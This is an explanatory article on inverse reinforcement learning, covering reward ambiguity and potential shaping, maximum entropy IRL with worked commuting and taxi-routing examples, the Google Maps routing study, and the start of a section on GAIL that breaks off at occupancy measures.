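# Inverse reinforcement learning, from maximum entropy methods to GAIL, AIRL, RLHF and DPO

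## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming the agent pursues that reward at least approximately. The name also covers the algorithms that attempt it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a number scoring each step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total.

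Rewards are often hard to write down. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that has to merge into dense motorway traffic. A designer might award +1 for an action that reduces the speed difference between the two cars near the junction, and −1 for one that increases it. This captures one thing careful drivers do but leaves out the distances to the cars in front and behind. The designer has to add a term for each distance and find its weight by trial and error. Recordings of people merging are much easier to get, and IRL is an attempt to infer the terms and weights from them. In an early and well-known application, researchers learned how an expert helicopter pilot traded off 24 features of the flight, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

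Developers now use a related procedure as part of training many language models. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward to the comparisons. Whether this counts as IRL depends on what IRL is meant to recover, and researchers have defined that goal in several ways.

### Rewards, policies and values

Most work on the subject describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities (the dynamics), which are the probabilities of each possible next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. It also has a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

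A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. When an agent follows a policy it produces a trajectory, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

Three further quantities recur throughout the literature, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define them in the standard way. The value V(s) of a policy is the return it can expect from state s onwards. Its Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy from then on. The two satisfy the Bellman equation:

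Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where E stands for the average over possible next states. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in that state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and under a policy that is optimal from every state no action has a positive advantage, since otherwise switching to that action would be an improvement.

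The same terms apply to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics just append that token to the text.

### Turning the problem round

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour for machine learning. The reward functions of animals and people cannot be observed directly, and Russell saw inferring them as a way to build computational models of their behaviour. The paper cites studies of foraging bees and of when horses switch from a trot to a gallop.

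Two other fields had studied this problem earlier. In control theory, inverse optimal control looks for the cost function that a given controller minimises. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace it to a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman. In economics, work on dynamic discrete choice estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions they make over time. Skalse and colleagues point out that economists have studied at length which preferences such data can determine.

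*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for this problem. The learner is given the whole MDP except the reward, along with an expert's policy or, more realistically, a set of demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of the expert's behaviour. The task is to find a reward for which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

Inferring a reward may be unnecessary if the aim is a machine that drives like the expert, since one could train it directly to copy the expert's actions.

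### Copying the expert, and how errors compound

That simpler approach is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It is older than IRL and can work well. Osa and colleagues describe ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project in which a neural network with one hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from 30-by-32-pixel camera images.

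Cloning runs into trouble because a driver's actions affect what the driver sees next. Supervised learning assumes that the examples in training and in use come from the same distribution, and a cloned policy breaks that assumption as soon as it acts. If the clone drifts a little towards the verge, where the expert never went, the recordings contain no example of how to steer back, so the clone is more likely to err again.

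Ross and Bagnell (2010) quantify this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits. The clone's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. At each of the T steps, the clone has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that mistake, it may reach states so unfamiliar that it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these gives T × ε × T, or T²ε.

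The bound is tight in the sense that, on some problems, a clone's loss does grow with the square of T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one such problem from imitation learning and one from sequence prediction. In the sequence prediction problem, a model that learned to predict the next item from the correct previous item has to predict from its own previous guess.

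The same paper contains a better bound for a learner that disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states it reaches itself. The learner's extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the quadratic bound is 10, whereas the linear bound with u = 1 is 0.1.

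The comparison makes the second method look somewhat better than it is. When a single mistake cannot be corrected, such as driving off a cliff, u can be of order T and the bound is quadratic again, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Also, one ε measures error on the expert's states, while the other measures error on the learner's states, which may be more unusual and harder to get right.

Making errors rare in the states the learner reaches requires the expert's help in those states. Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), that collects this help. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again on everything so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does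 nearly as well on its own states as the best single policy could have done on all the states collected. On a 3D racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods. But it needs an expert who stays available to label situations that no expert would have got into, and for many data sets, such as old recordings of traffic, no such expert exists.

These are all worst-case results, and newer theory is more favourable to cloning under some conditions. Still, compounding error is the classic reason for wanting to learn more than a copy of the behaviour. A second reason is transfer. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, observe that even a slight change in the environment, such as in the transition noise, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies and an algorithm can optimise it again. This argument holds only if the learned reward is the right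 one.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

We often cannot know whether an inferred reward is right, even with more data, because the inverse problem is ill-posed. Many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well.

The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A learner that only requires the expert to be optimal may output this reward.

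Rescaling is a milder case. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so observing an optimal agent reveals nothing about the absolute scale of its rewards.

The equations of Ng and Russell show how large the set of candidates is. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays, which means that the expert's action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action a leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition from the Bellman equation; the reward of the current state drops out because it is the same for every action. Now write R for the list of rewards, P for the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, Pₐ for the table under action a,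 and I for the identity matrix. The values of the states are (I − γP)⁻¹R, so the condition becomes

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each line of this is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. R = 0 satisfies all of them, and any positive multiple of a solution, or sum of two solutions, is also a solution. The solutions therefore form a cone, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one point in the cone over another.

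Ng and Russell therefore used a rule of thumb to choose among the solutions. They looked for the reward under which the expert's actions beat the next-best actions by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. This problem can be written as a linear programme and solved quickly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also contains versions for very large state spaces and for cases where the learner has only trajectories. The rule is sensible, but it comes from the designers' preferences about what rewards should look like rather than from the data.

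The most instructive ambiguity goes by the name of potential shaping. It comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who were working on ordinary reinforcement learning, where designers like to add small bonuses that guide a learner towards a distant goal. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state (and zero to any state where the task ends). Then replace the reward by

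R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new reward can look nothing like the old one, yet it has the same optimal policies. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory of n steps, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As the trajectory gets longer, γⁿ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term if Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy that starts from the same state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change. Skalse and colleagues give this argument and note that V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage, which is their difference, stays the same.

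The 1999 paper also includes the converse result that positive rescaling and potential shaping are the only changes to a reward that are safe in every MDP. Any other change can make a bad policy look optimal unless there are further assumptions about the environment. Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Potential shaping would have offset the reward for riding towards the goal with an equal penalty for riding away.

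This freedom is useful to a designer who wants to add hints, but it makes the expert's goal harder for an observer to infer. Suppose the potential Φ(s) is the value of s under the optimal policy. The average shaped reward of an action is then its optimal advantage, which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. A learner could settle on that average as its answer. It would explain the expert's behaviour perfectly but only restate the expert's policy, and an agent that optimised it would keep choosing the old actions after the environment had changed.

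Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the candidate rewards lead to the same result in the application. They also work out formally which ambiguities remain for different kinds of data.

### A driver with three routes

For example, an expert driver can take three routes from home to work each morning: the motorway, a back road or a scenic road. Over a long record, the driver takes the motorway on 70% of days, the back road on 20% and the scenic road on 10%. Modelled as an MDP, the commute has only one real decision, which the driver makes at home. Each choice leads with certainty along one road to work, so a trajectory is a route.

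Behavioural cloning only counts how often the driver takes each route. It returns a policy that picks the routes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and errors cannot compound because each trip involves only one decision. But the counts include no information about journey time or scenery, so they are no use when the driver moves to another town.

IRL in its original form assumes that the expert is optimal. If the motorway were strictly the best route, an optimal driver would take it every day, but this driver takes another route three mornings in ten. The driver's actual policy is therefore optimal only under rewards that score the three routes equally. Any mixture of routes is optimal under such a reward, so the learner infers that the driver is indifferent, even though the driver takes the motorway seven times as often as the scenic road. Inferring a preference from these frequencies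 requires a model of how rewards affect how often the driver takes each route, in which the driver usually, but not always, takes the better one.

Potential shaping also applies here. If the motorway has a potential of 4, and home, work and the other two roads have a potential of zero, the shaped reward adds 4γ for joining the motorway and subtracts 4 for leaving it. After discounting, the subtraction is also 4γ, so the two cancel and each route's total is unchanged. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether the driver enjoys slip roads and hates exits or does not care about either.

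Researchers have responded to these difficulties with four views of what a method should recover.

On one view, the goal is to find the reward that best explains the behaviour. For the driver, this means finding route scores that make the 70/20/10 record as probable as possible under a model of noisy choice. Maximum entropy IRL takes this approach, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) extends it, aiming to find a reward that still applies when the environment changes.

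Some methods aim only to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until its trajectories are hard to distinguish from the expert's. If the expert is a driver, any policy that reproduces the driver's pattern of behaviour is sufficient, whatever the driver's reasons were.

A reward can also come from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two trajectories or answers they prefer, as if the driver were choosing between pairs of routes. Developers fit a reward model to these preferences, then optimise a policy against it.

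The last view treats the reward as implicit in the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits a policy directly to the comparisons. One can then calculate the reward that the policy implicitly optimises from the ratio of its probabilities to those of the model it started from.

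## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many rewards can fit the same expert behaviour, and Ng and Russell chose among them using a rule of thumb about what rewards should look like. Maximum entropy IRL replaces this rule with the statistical principle that the learner should infer no preferences beyond those the demonstrations require. It builds on an earlier method that did not need to find the expert's reward.

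### Matching feature expectations

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known state features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature in φ(s) is between 0 and 1. In a driving task, for example, the features might include whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown, and their absolute values sum to at most 1.

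Under this assumption, the return of a policy depends on only a few numbers. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum and the expected return is w·μ(π). Policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations of two policies are within distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε. A learner can thus do as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function by matching the expert's feature expectations, without learning the weights.

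Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. It starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give a margin above ε. At that point, some mixture of the listed policies, in which the agent picks one at random at the start and keeps using it, has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows a little faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. If the true reward is only roughly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

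Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. It need not recover the expert's behaviour either. Suppose the driver with three routes to work needs 20 minutes by the motorway, 25 by the back road and 30 by the scenic road, and that journey time is the only feature. The driver takes these routes on 70%, 20% and 10% of days, which averages 22 minutes. Taking the motorway on 60% of days and the back road on 40% also averages 22 minutes, as does taking the motorway on 80% and the scenic road on 20%. All three match the feature expectation, but they are very different predictions of which route the driver will take.

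### Margins and priors

Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich proposed maximum margin planning in 2006. Oh's lecture slides, *Robot Learning*, present it as a quadratic programme. The aim is to find small weights under which each demonstrated path scores higher than every alternative, by a wider margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Where no weights achieve this, the programme allows violations but penalises them. The method needs relatively little computation because it only requires a planner that finds the best path. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that often no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the rest. The driver is an example, because each morning's trip requires its route to score higher than the other two.

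Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior over the candidate rewards and updates it on the demonstrations by Bayes' rule. The update requires the probability of each action under a given reward. The method assumes that P(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the Q-function of the optimal policy for that reward, so better actions are more probable but no action is impossible. The resulting distribution at least shows how much ambiguity remains. If two rewards predict the same actions, the demonstrations don't change their relative probability, which depends only on the prior.

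### The least committal distribution

Ziebart and colleagues kept feature matching as a constraint and applied it to a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Many distributions satisfy the constraint, as the three drivers who average 22 minutes illustrate. They chose the one with the highest entropy, following a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution P is −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), summed over trajectories τ. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Any distribution with lower entropy would favour some trajectories over others in ways that the feature totals do not justify.

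In the commuting example, the 80/20 driver has an entropy of 0.50, the 60/40 driver 0.67 and the real driver 0.80. The maximum is about 0.81, for a driver who takes the three routes on roughly 68%, 24% and 8% of days. These percentages are close to the real driver's record, although the only input was the average journey time.

The form of the solution follows from a short calculation. Take an environment without randomness, write f(τ) for the feature totals along a trajectory and f̃ for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to

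maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

Attach a multiplier θ to each feature constraint and a multiplier λ to the last one, and set the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

The quantity θ·f(τ) is the return of the trajectory τ under a reward that is linear in the features with weights θ, so the multipliers are reward weights. The exponential form follows from the maximum entropy principle and needs no further assumption. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

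This removes some of the ambiguity that affected the first algorithms. A reward of zero everywhere now predicts that all trajectories are equally likely, which can be checked against the demonstrations. Doubling the rewards also changes the predictions, because it makes the agent choose the better trajectory more reliably. Potential shaping still does not change the predictions, because it adds the same amount to the total reward of every trajectory between the same two endpoints, and dividing by Z cancels it.

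It remains to find θ. Maximising entropy under these constraints is equivalent to choosing the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Their average log probability is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the average of the features under the model. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E[f(τ)],

the expert's features minus the model's features. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. L has a single peak, so an algorithm that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower one.

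When the likelihood is at its maximum, the gradient is zero and the expected features match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee holds for an agent that samples its trajectories from the fitted distribution. An agent that always takes the highest-reward trajectory, as a navigation app does when it recommends one route, follows a different policy, and its features may not match the expert's.

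### Fitting the three routes

Each route has its own feature, equal to 1 when the driver takes that route. With all weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third. The first gradient is the observed route frequencies minus the model's probabilities, or (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) = (+0.367, −0.133, −0.233). A step of size 1 along this gradient changes the model's probabilities to 46%, 28% and 25%. The next gradient, (+0.236, −0.081, −0.155), is smaller and points in nearly the same direction.

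Gradient ascent converges when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies. Adding a constant to all three rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so we can fix the motorway's reward at 0. The back road then has a reward of log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25 and the scenic road log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95. The original IRL formulation could only conclude that the driver was indifferent. This model infers the order and strength of the driver's preferences, with strength measured relative to the inconsistency of the driver's choices. If we doubled these rewards, the model would predict the motorway on 91% of days instead of 70%.

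With one feature per route, the reward only encodes the route frequencies and is no more useful in a new town than a cloned policy. Using journey time as the only feature gives a more useful reward, with a penalty of about 0.21 per minute. This reward fits the old record slightly less well (68%, 24% and 8%), but it can be applied anywhere. For example, it predicts that this driver will choose a 15-minute road over a 20-minute one on about 74% of days. How well a learned reward transfers therefore depends heavily on the features, which the designer still has to supply.

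### Two passes over the road network

Z is a sum over all trajectories. This sum is trivial to compute for three routes, but 30 two-way forks in a row produce over a billion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all by working through the states instead, in a backward pass and then a forward pass.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the model with three equally good paths from A to B. Suppose one path runs directly to B, the other two share a road to a junction C before splitting, and all rewards are zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

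The backward pass computes Z(s) for each state s, the sum of the exponentiated returns of all paths from s to the destination. It starts with Z(B) = 1 at the destination and moves back one step at a time. Each action contributes exp(reward) times the Z of the state it leads to, and the Z of a state is the sum of its actions' contributions. Two roads lead from C to B, so Z(C) = 2. From A, the direct road contributes 1 and the road to C contributes 2, so Z(A) = 3. The probability of an action is its contribution divided by the Z of the current state. At A, this is 1/3 for the direct road and 2/3 for the road to C. At C, each road has probability 1/2, so every path from A to B has probability 1/3.

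The forward pass computes how often the model visits each state. It places a probability of 1 on the start and passes it along according to these action probabilities, so that C receives 2/3 and B receives 1. Adding up the visits over all time steps and multiplying them by each state's features gives the model's features. The algorithm subtracts these from the expert's features, uses the difference to adjust the weights, and runs both passes again.

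The action model of Bayesian IRL would split the probability at this junction differently. At A, the best paths through the two actions are equally good, so each action gets 50%, and the three paths get 50%, 25% and 25%. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the split would also change on the return trip. A path can lose probability just because it has more forks, and the path with the highest reward need not be the most probable. Statisticians who model sequences call this problem label bias.

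The path-based model also gives odd results. If the direct road split around a traffic island, the model would count it as two paths, and the road's share at A would rise from a third to a half. A much later study of Google Maps provides some data on which model better matches real drivers.

### When the environment is random

In many problems an action can have several outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying the exponentiated return by the probabilities of the transitions along the way:

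P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

They offered this as an approximation for cases where the randomness has little effect on behaviour. It can be badly wrong in other cases. For example, suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.5 on average, but the formula gives it a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 15.7, compared with e¹ ≈ 2.7 for the sure reward. The agent is therefore predicted to choose the gamble with a probability of about 85%.

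This happens because the exponential applies to the outcome, which the agent does not know when it chooses. A lucky trajectory has a high return, so the formula makes it likely, as if the agent could choose the outcome. The formula gives the winning trajectory a probability of 80%, although an agent that always gambled would win only one time in ten. A learner that uses this model therefore misinterprets cautious behaviour. If an agent usually takes the sure reward, the learner has to infer that the agent places little value on the prize.

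Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to random dynamics, and the version that became standard is that of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. It changes the quantity to maximise. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, each given what the agent has seen up to that point. The randomness of the environment does not count, and the transition probabilities stay as they are. Maximising causal entropy under the feature constraint leads to three equations:

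Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first is the standard Bellman equation. The second replaces the value of the best action with a smoothed maximum, which is always somewhat higher. The difference amounts to a bonus for keeping the policy random, which is why the solution Q is called the soft Q-function.

In the example, Q is 1 for the sure reward and 0.5 for the gamble. The probabilities are in the ratio e¹ to e⁰·⁵, so the agent takes the sure reward about 62% of the time. The only difference between the two versions is that the causal one averages values over outcomes before exponentiating, whereas the earlier formula exponentiates first, which makes this gamble as attractive as a sure reward of 2.76. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome, so the correction makes no difference to route choice on a fixed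 road network.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The 2008 paper tested the method on a road network, using GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers that covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The traces were split into about 13,000 trips, and the roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or went round in circles were discarded. A fifth of the remaining trips were used for training and the other 7,403 for testing. The map had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. Twenty-two features described each route by its mileage on each road type, speed class and number of lanes, and by its number of turns of each kind.

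Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end points. One baseline predicted the fastest route based on road speeds.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action model of Bayesian IRL, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
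| Action model of Bayesian IRL, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy IRL came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant. It beat the action model by only one or two percentage points at predicting a single route, but its advantage in log probability was 1.06, which means that the average trip was nearly three times as likely under the maximum entropy model.

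The researchers fitted the model on a fixed set of reasonably good paths, rather than all possible paths, to save time and limit the role of circular routes. The comparison therefore tests the model more than the full algorithm.

Route probabilities also make it possible to guess where a driver is going. A driver who has travelled from A to B is unlikely to be heading for a destination if B is a detour on the way there. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination given the route so far is proportional to its prior probability times Z from B to the destination, divided by Z from A to the destination. Maximum margin planning does not allow this calculation because it ranks paths without giving them probabilities.

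### Exact inference

The 2008 algorithm does not quite compute the distribution its formula defines, at least when the dynamics are random. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, traced the discrepancy to the forward pass, which uses the real transition probabilities, whereas the formula gives extra weight to transitions that lead to higher reward. They gave the formula a better justification by deriving it from a different problem, which is to find the trajectory distribution closest to the dynamics among all those that match the expert's features. They measured closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They also constructed forward and backward passes that compute the resulting visit frequencies exactly for demonstrations of any length.

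Each algorithm learned from 50 demonstrations on FrozenLake, a toy problem with 16 states and unreliable movement, and the experiment was repeated 50 times. The loss was the value an agent gives up by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, summed over the states. It averaged 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a revised version from 2010.

That is a large gain, but it was measured on one tiny problem, without a causal entropy method for comparison. The proof that the 2008 algorithm fails to follow the formula also gives some reason to hesitate. It uses an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The algorithm predicts equal visits to all states whatever the reward, while the formula does not. But no agent could influence where it goes in this environment, so we would observe equal visits, as the algorithm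 predicts and contrary to the formula.

Snoswell and colleagues then tested their algorithm on a Porto taxi data set with 19,359 usable trips on a map of 292,604 road segments. It predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than the shortest-path rule and no better than expected from random weights. Its overlap with the real routes was about a tenth of the rule's. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier Pittsburgh study, where the same model beat a similar rule on a similar map. That study's restricted set of candidate paths may explain some of the difference. Results with this method seem to depend a good deal on how researchers implement it.

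### Rewards that are not linear

A weighted sum of features cannot express every preference. A driver may like wide roads but dislike them near schools, and no choice of weights on width and schools captures this preference. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the sum with a neural network that maps a state's features to its reward.

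Using a neural network for the reward requires few other changes to the method. The gradient with respect to a state's reward is the number of times the expert visits that state minus the number of times the model does. Backpropagation uses this difference to adjust the network's weights. The planning step averages the values of the next states before taking the smoothed maximum, so the method is the causal version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

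Wulfmeier and colleagues devised a test, Binaryworld, with a reward that no linear function of the features can represent. Each cell of a grid is red or blue, and the features are the colours of the cell and its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so the colour of any one cell is a poor guide to the reward. The network reconstructed the reward closely from demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random, and it outperformed linear maximum entropy IRL and two earlier non-linear methods. On an older benchmark with a simpler reward, it needed more demonstrations than the best of those methods to perform equally well.

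When a network represents the reward, the likelihood no longer has a single peak in the weights, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee no longer applies in its original form because it assumes a reward linear in the features.

### Routing in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran what was, to their knowledge, the largest test of these methods. They used a road network with about 200 million states and 110 million training routes from two weeks of trips navigated with the app. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also compressed the network, for instance by merging road segments that offer no choice of route, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on quality.

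A reward suits this application better than a learned policy would. People's road preferences are largely the same whatever their destination, so one reward serves for all trips, whereas a policy has to specify an action at each junction for each destination. Google can also compute the reward of every road segment in advance, then answer each request with a fast search for the best path.

Barnes and colleagues found that maximum margin planning, Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL are members of one family. They differ in how many steps ahead the model considers all possible paths before it assumes that the driver follows the best one. The number is zero for maximum margin planning, one for Bayesian IRL and every step for maximum entropy IRL. A new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), makes this number adjustable.

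RHIP worked best with ten steps, where it was more accurate than maximum entropy IRL and trained 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all the options over a short stretch and approximate beyond it, which would put real drivers between the path model and the action model. This explanation is a guess based on small differences.

The researchers compared the algorithms in nine metropolitan areas by the share of routes that each model predicted exactly. A simple reward was a linear function of road features, while the richest combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment.

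| Algorithm | Driving routes predicted exactly, linear reward | Same, richest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Google's existing method, travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, reached 42.7%. RHIP's lead over the next-best algorithm was 0.23 percentage points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers such as mopeds (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both leads significant and argue that their test was conservative, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Switching from the linear reward to the richest one mattered far more, improving every algorithm by between four and six points.

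Worldwide, the final model predicted 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned method, a relative improvement of about 16%. For two-wheeler routes, which the researchers could test only in the nine areas, the improvement was about 24%.

Much of the richest learned reward did not represent preferences in the ordinary sense. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is in fact never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave it a large positive reward to compensate for the error. This is valuable in a navigation product, but it means that the reward absorbs whatever helps explain the behaviour, including mistakes in the map. The correction for that gate doesn't help on any other road.

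The trips come from people who had navigation switched on and were presumably shown a suggested route. Some of their apparent preferences may come from following the older version of the app's suggestions.

The other difficulty was computation. A road network with loops has infinitely many paths, and Z is finite only if the probability of longer paths falls faster than their number grows. If every junction leads to three others, each further step triples the number of paths, so the reward for each step must be below −log 3, or about −1.1. Training with maximum entropy IRL therefore became unstable when rewards came too close to zero, and the researchers had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully to control it. RHIP avoids this problem by considering all paths only for a limited number of steps. Even so, the algorithm has to plan through the network again for every update of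 the reward, and training the global model took 1.4 GPU-years, even though the problem had a complete map and no randomness.

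## Matching behaviour without recovering the reward: GAIL

Google was willing to plan repeatedly because it needed the reward itself to find routes for new trips. Someone who wants a robot to walk like an expert may not need the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observed that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the resulting behaviour anyway. They asked why a learner should first do the heavy computation needed to find a reward, which explains the expert's actions but does not directly specify what to do.

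Behavioural cloning learns a policy without recovering a reward, but its errors compound. Ho and Ermon wanted to train a policy directly while still correcting it in the states it reaches on its own. They derived their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from an analysis of how IRL affects the learned policy.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted number of times the policy can expect to take each action in each state:

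ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)
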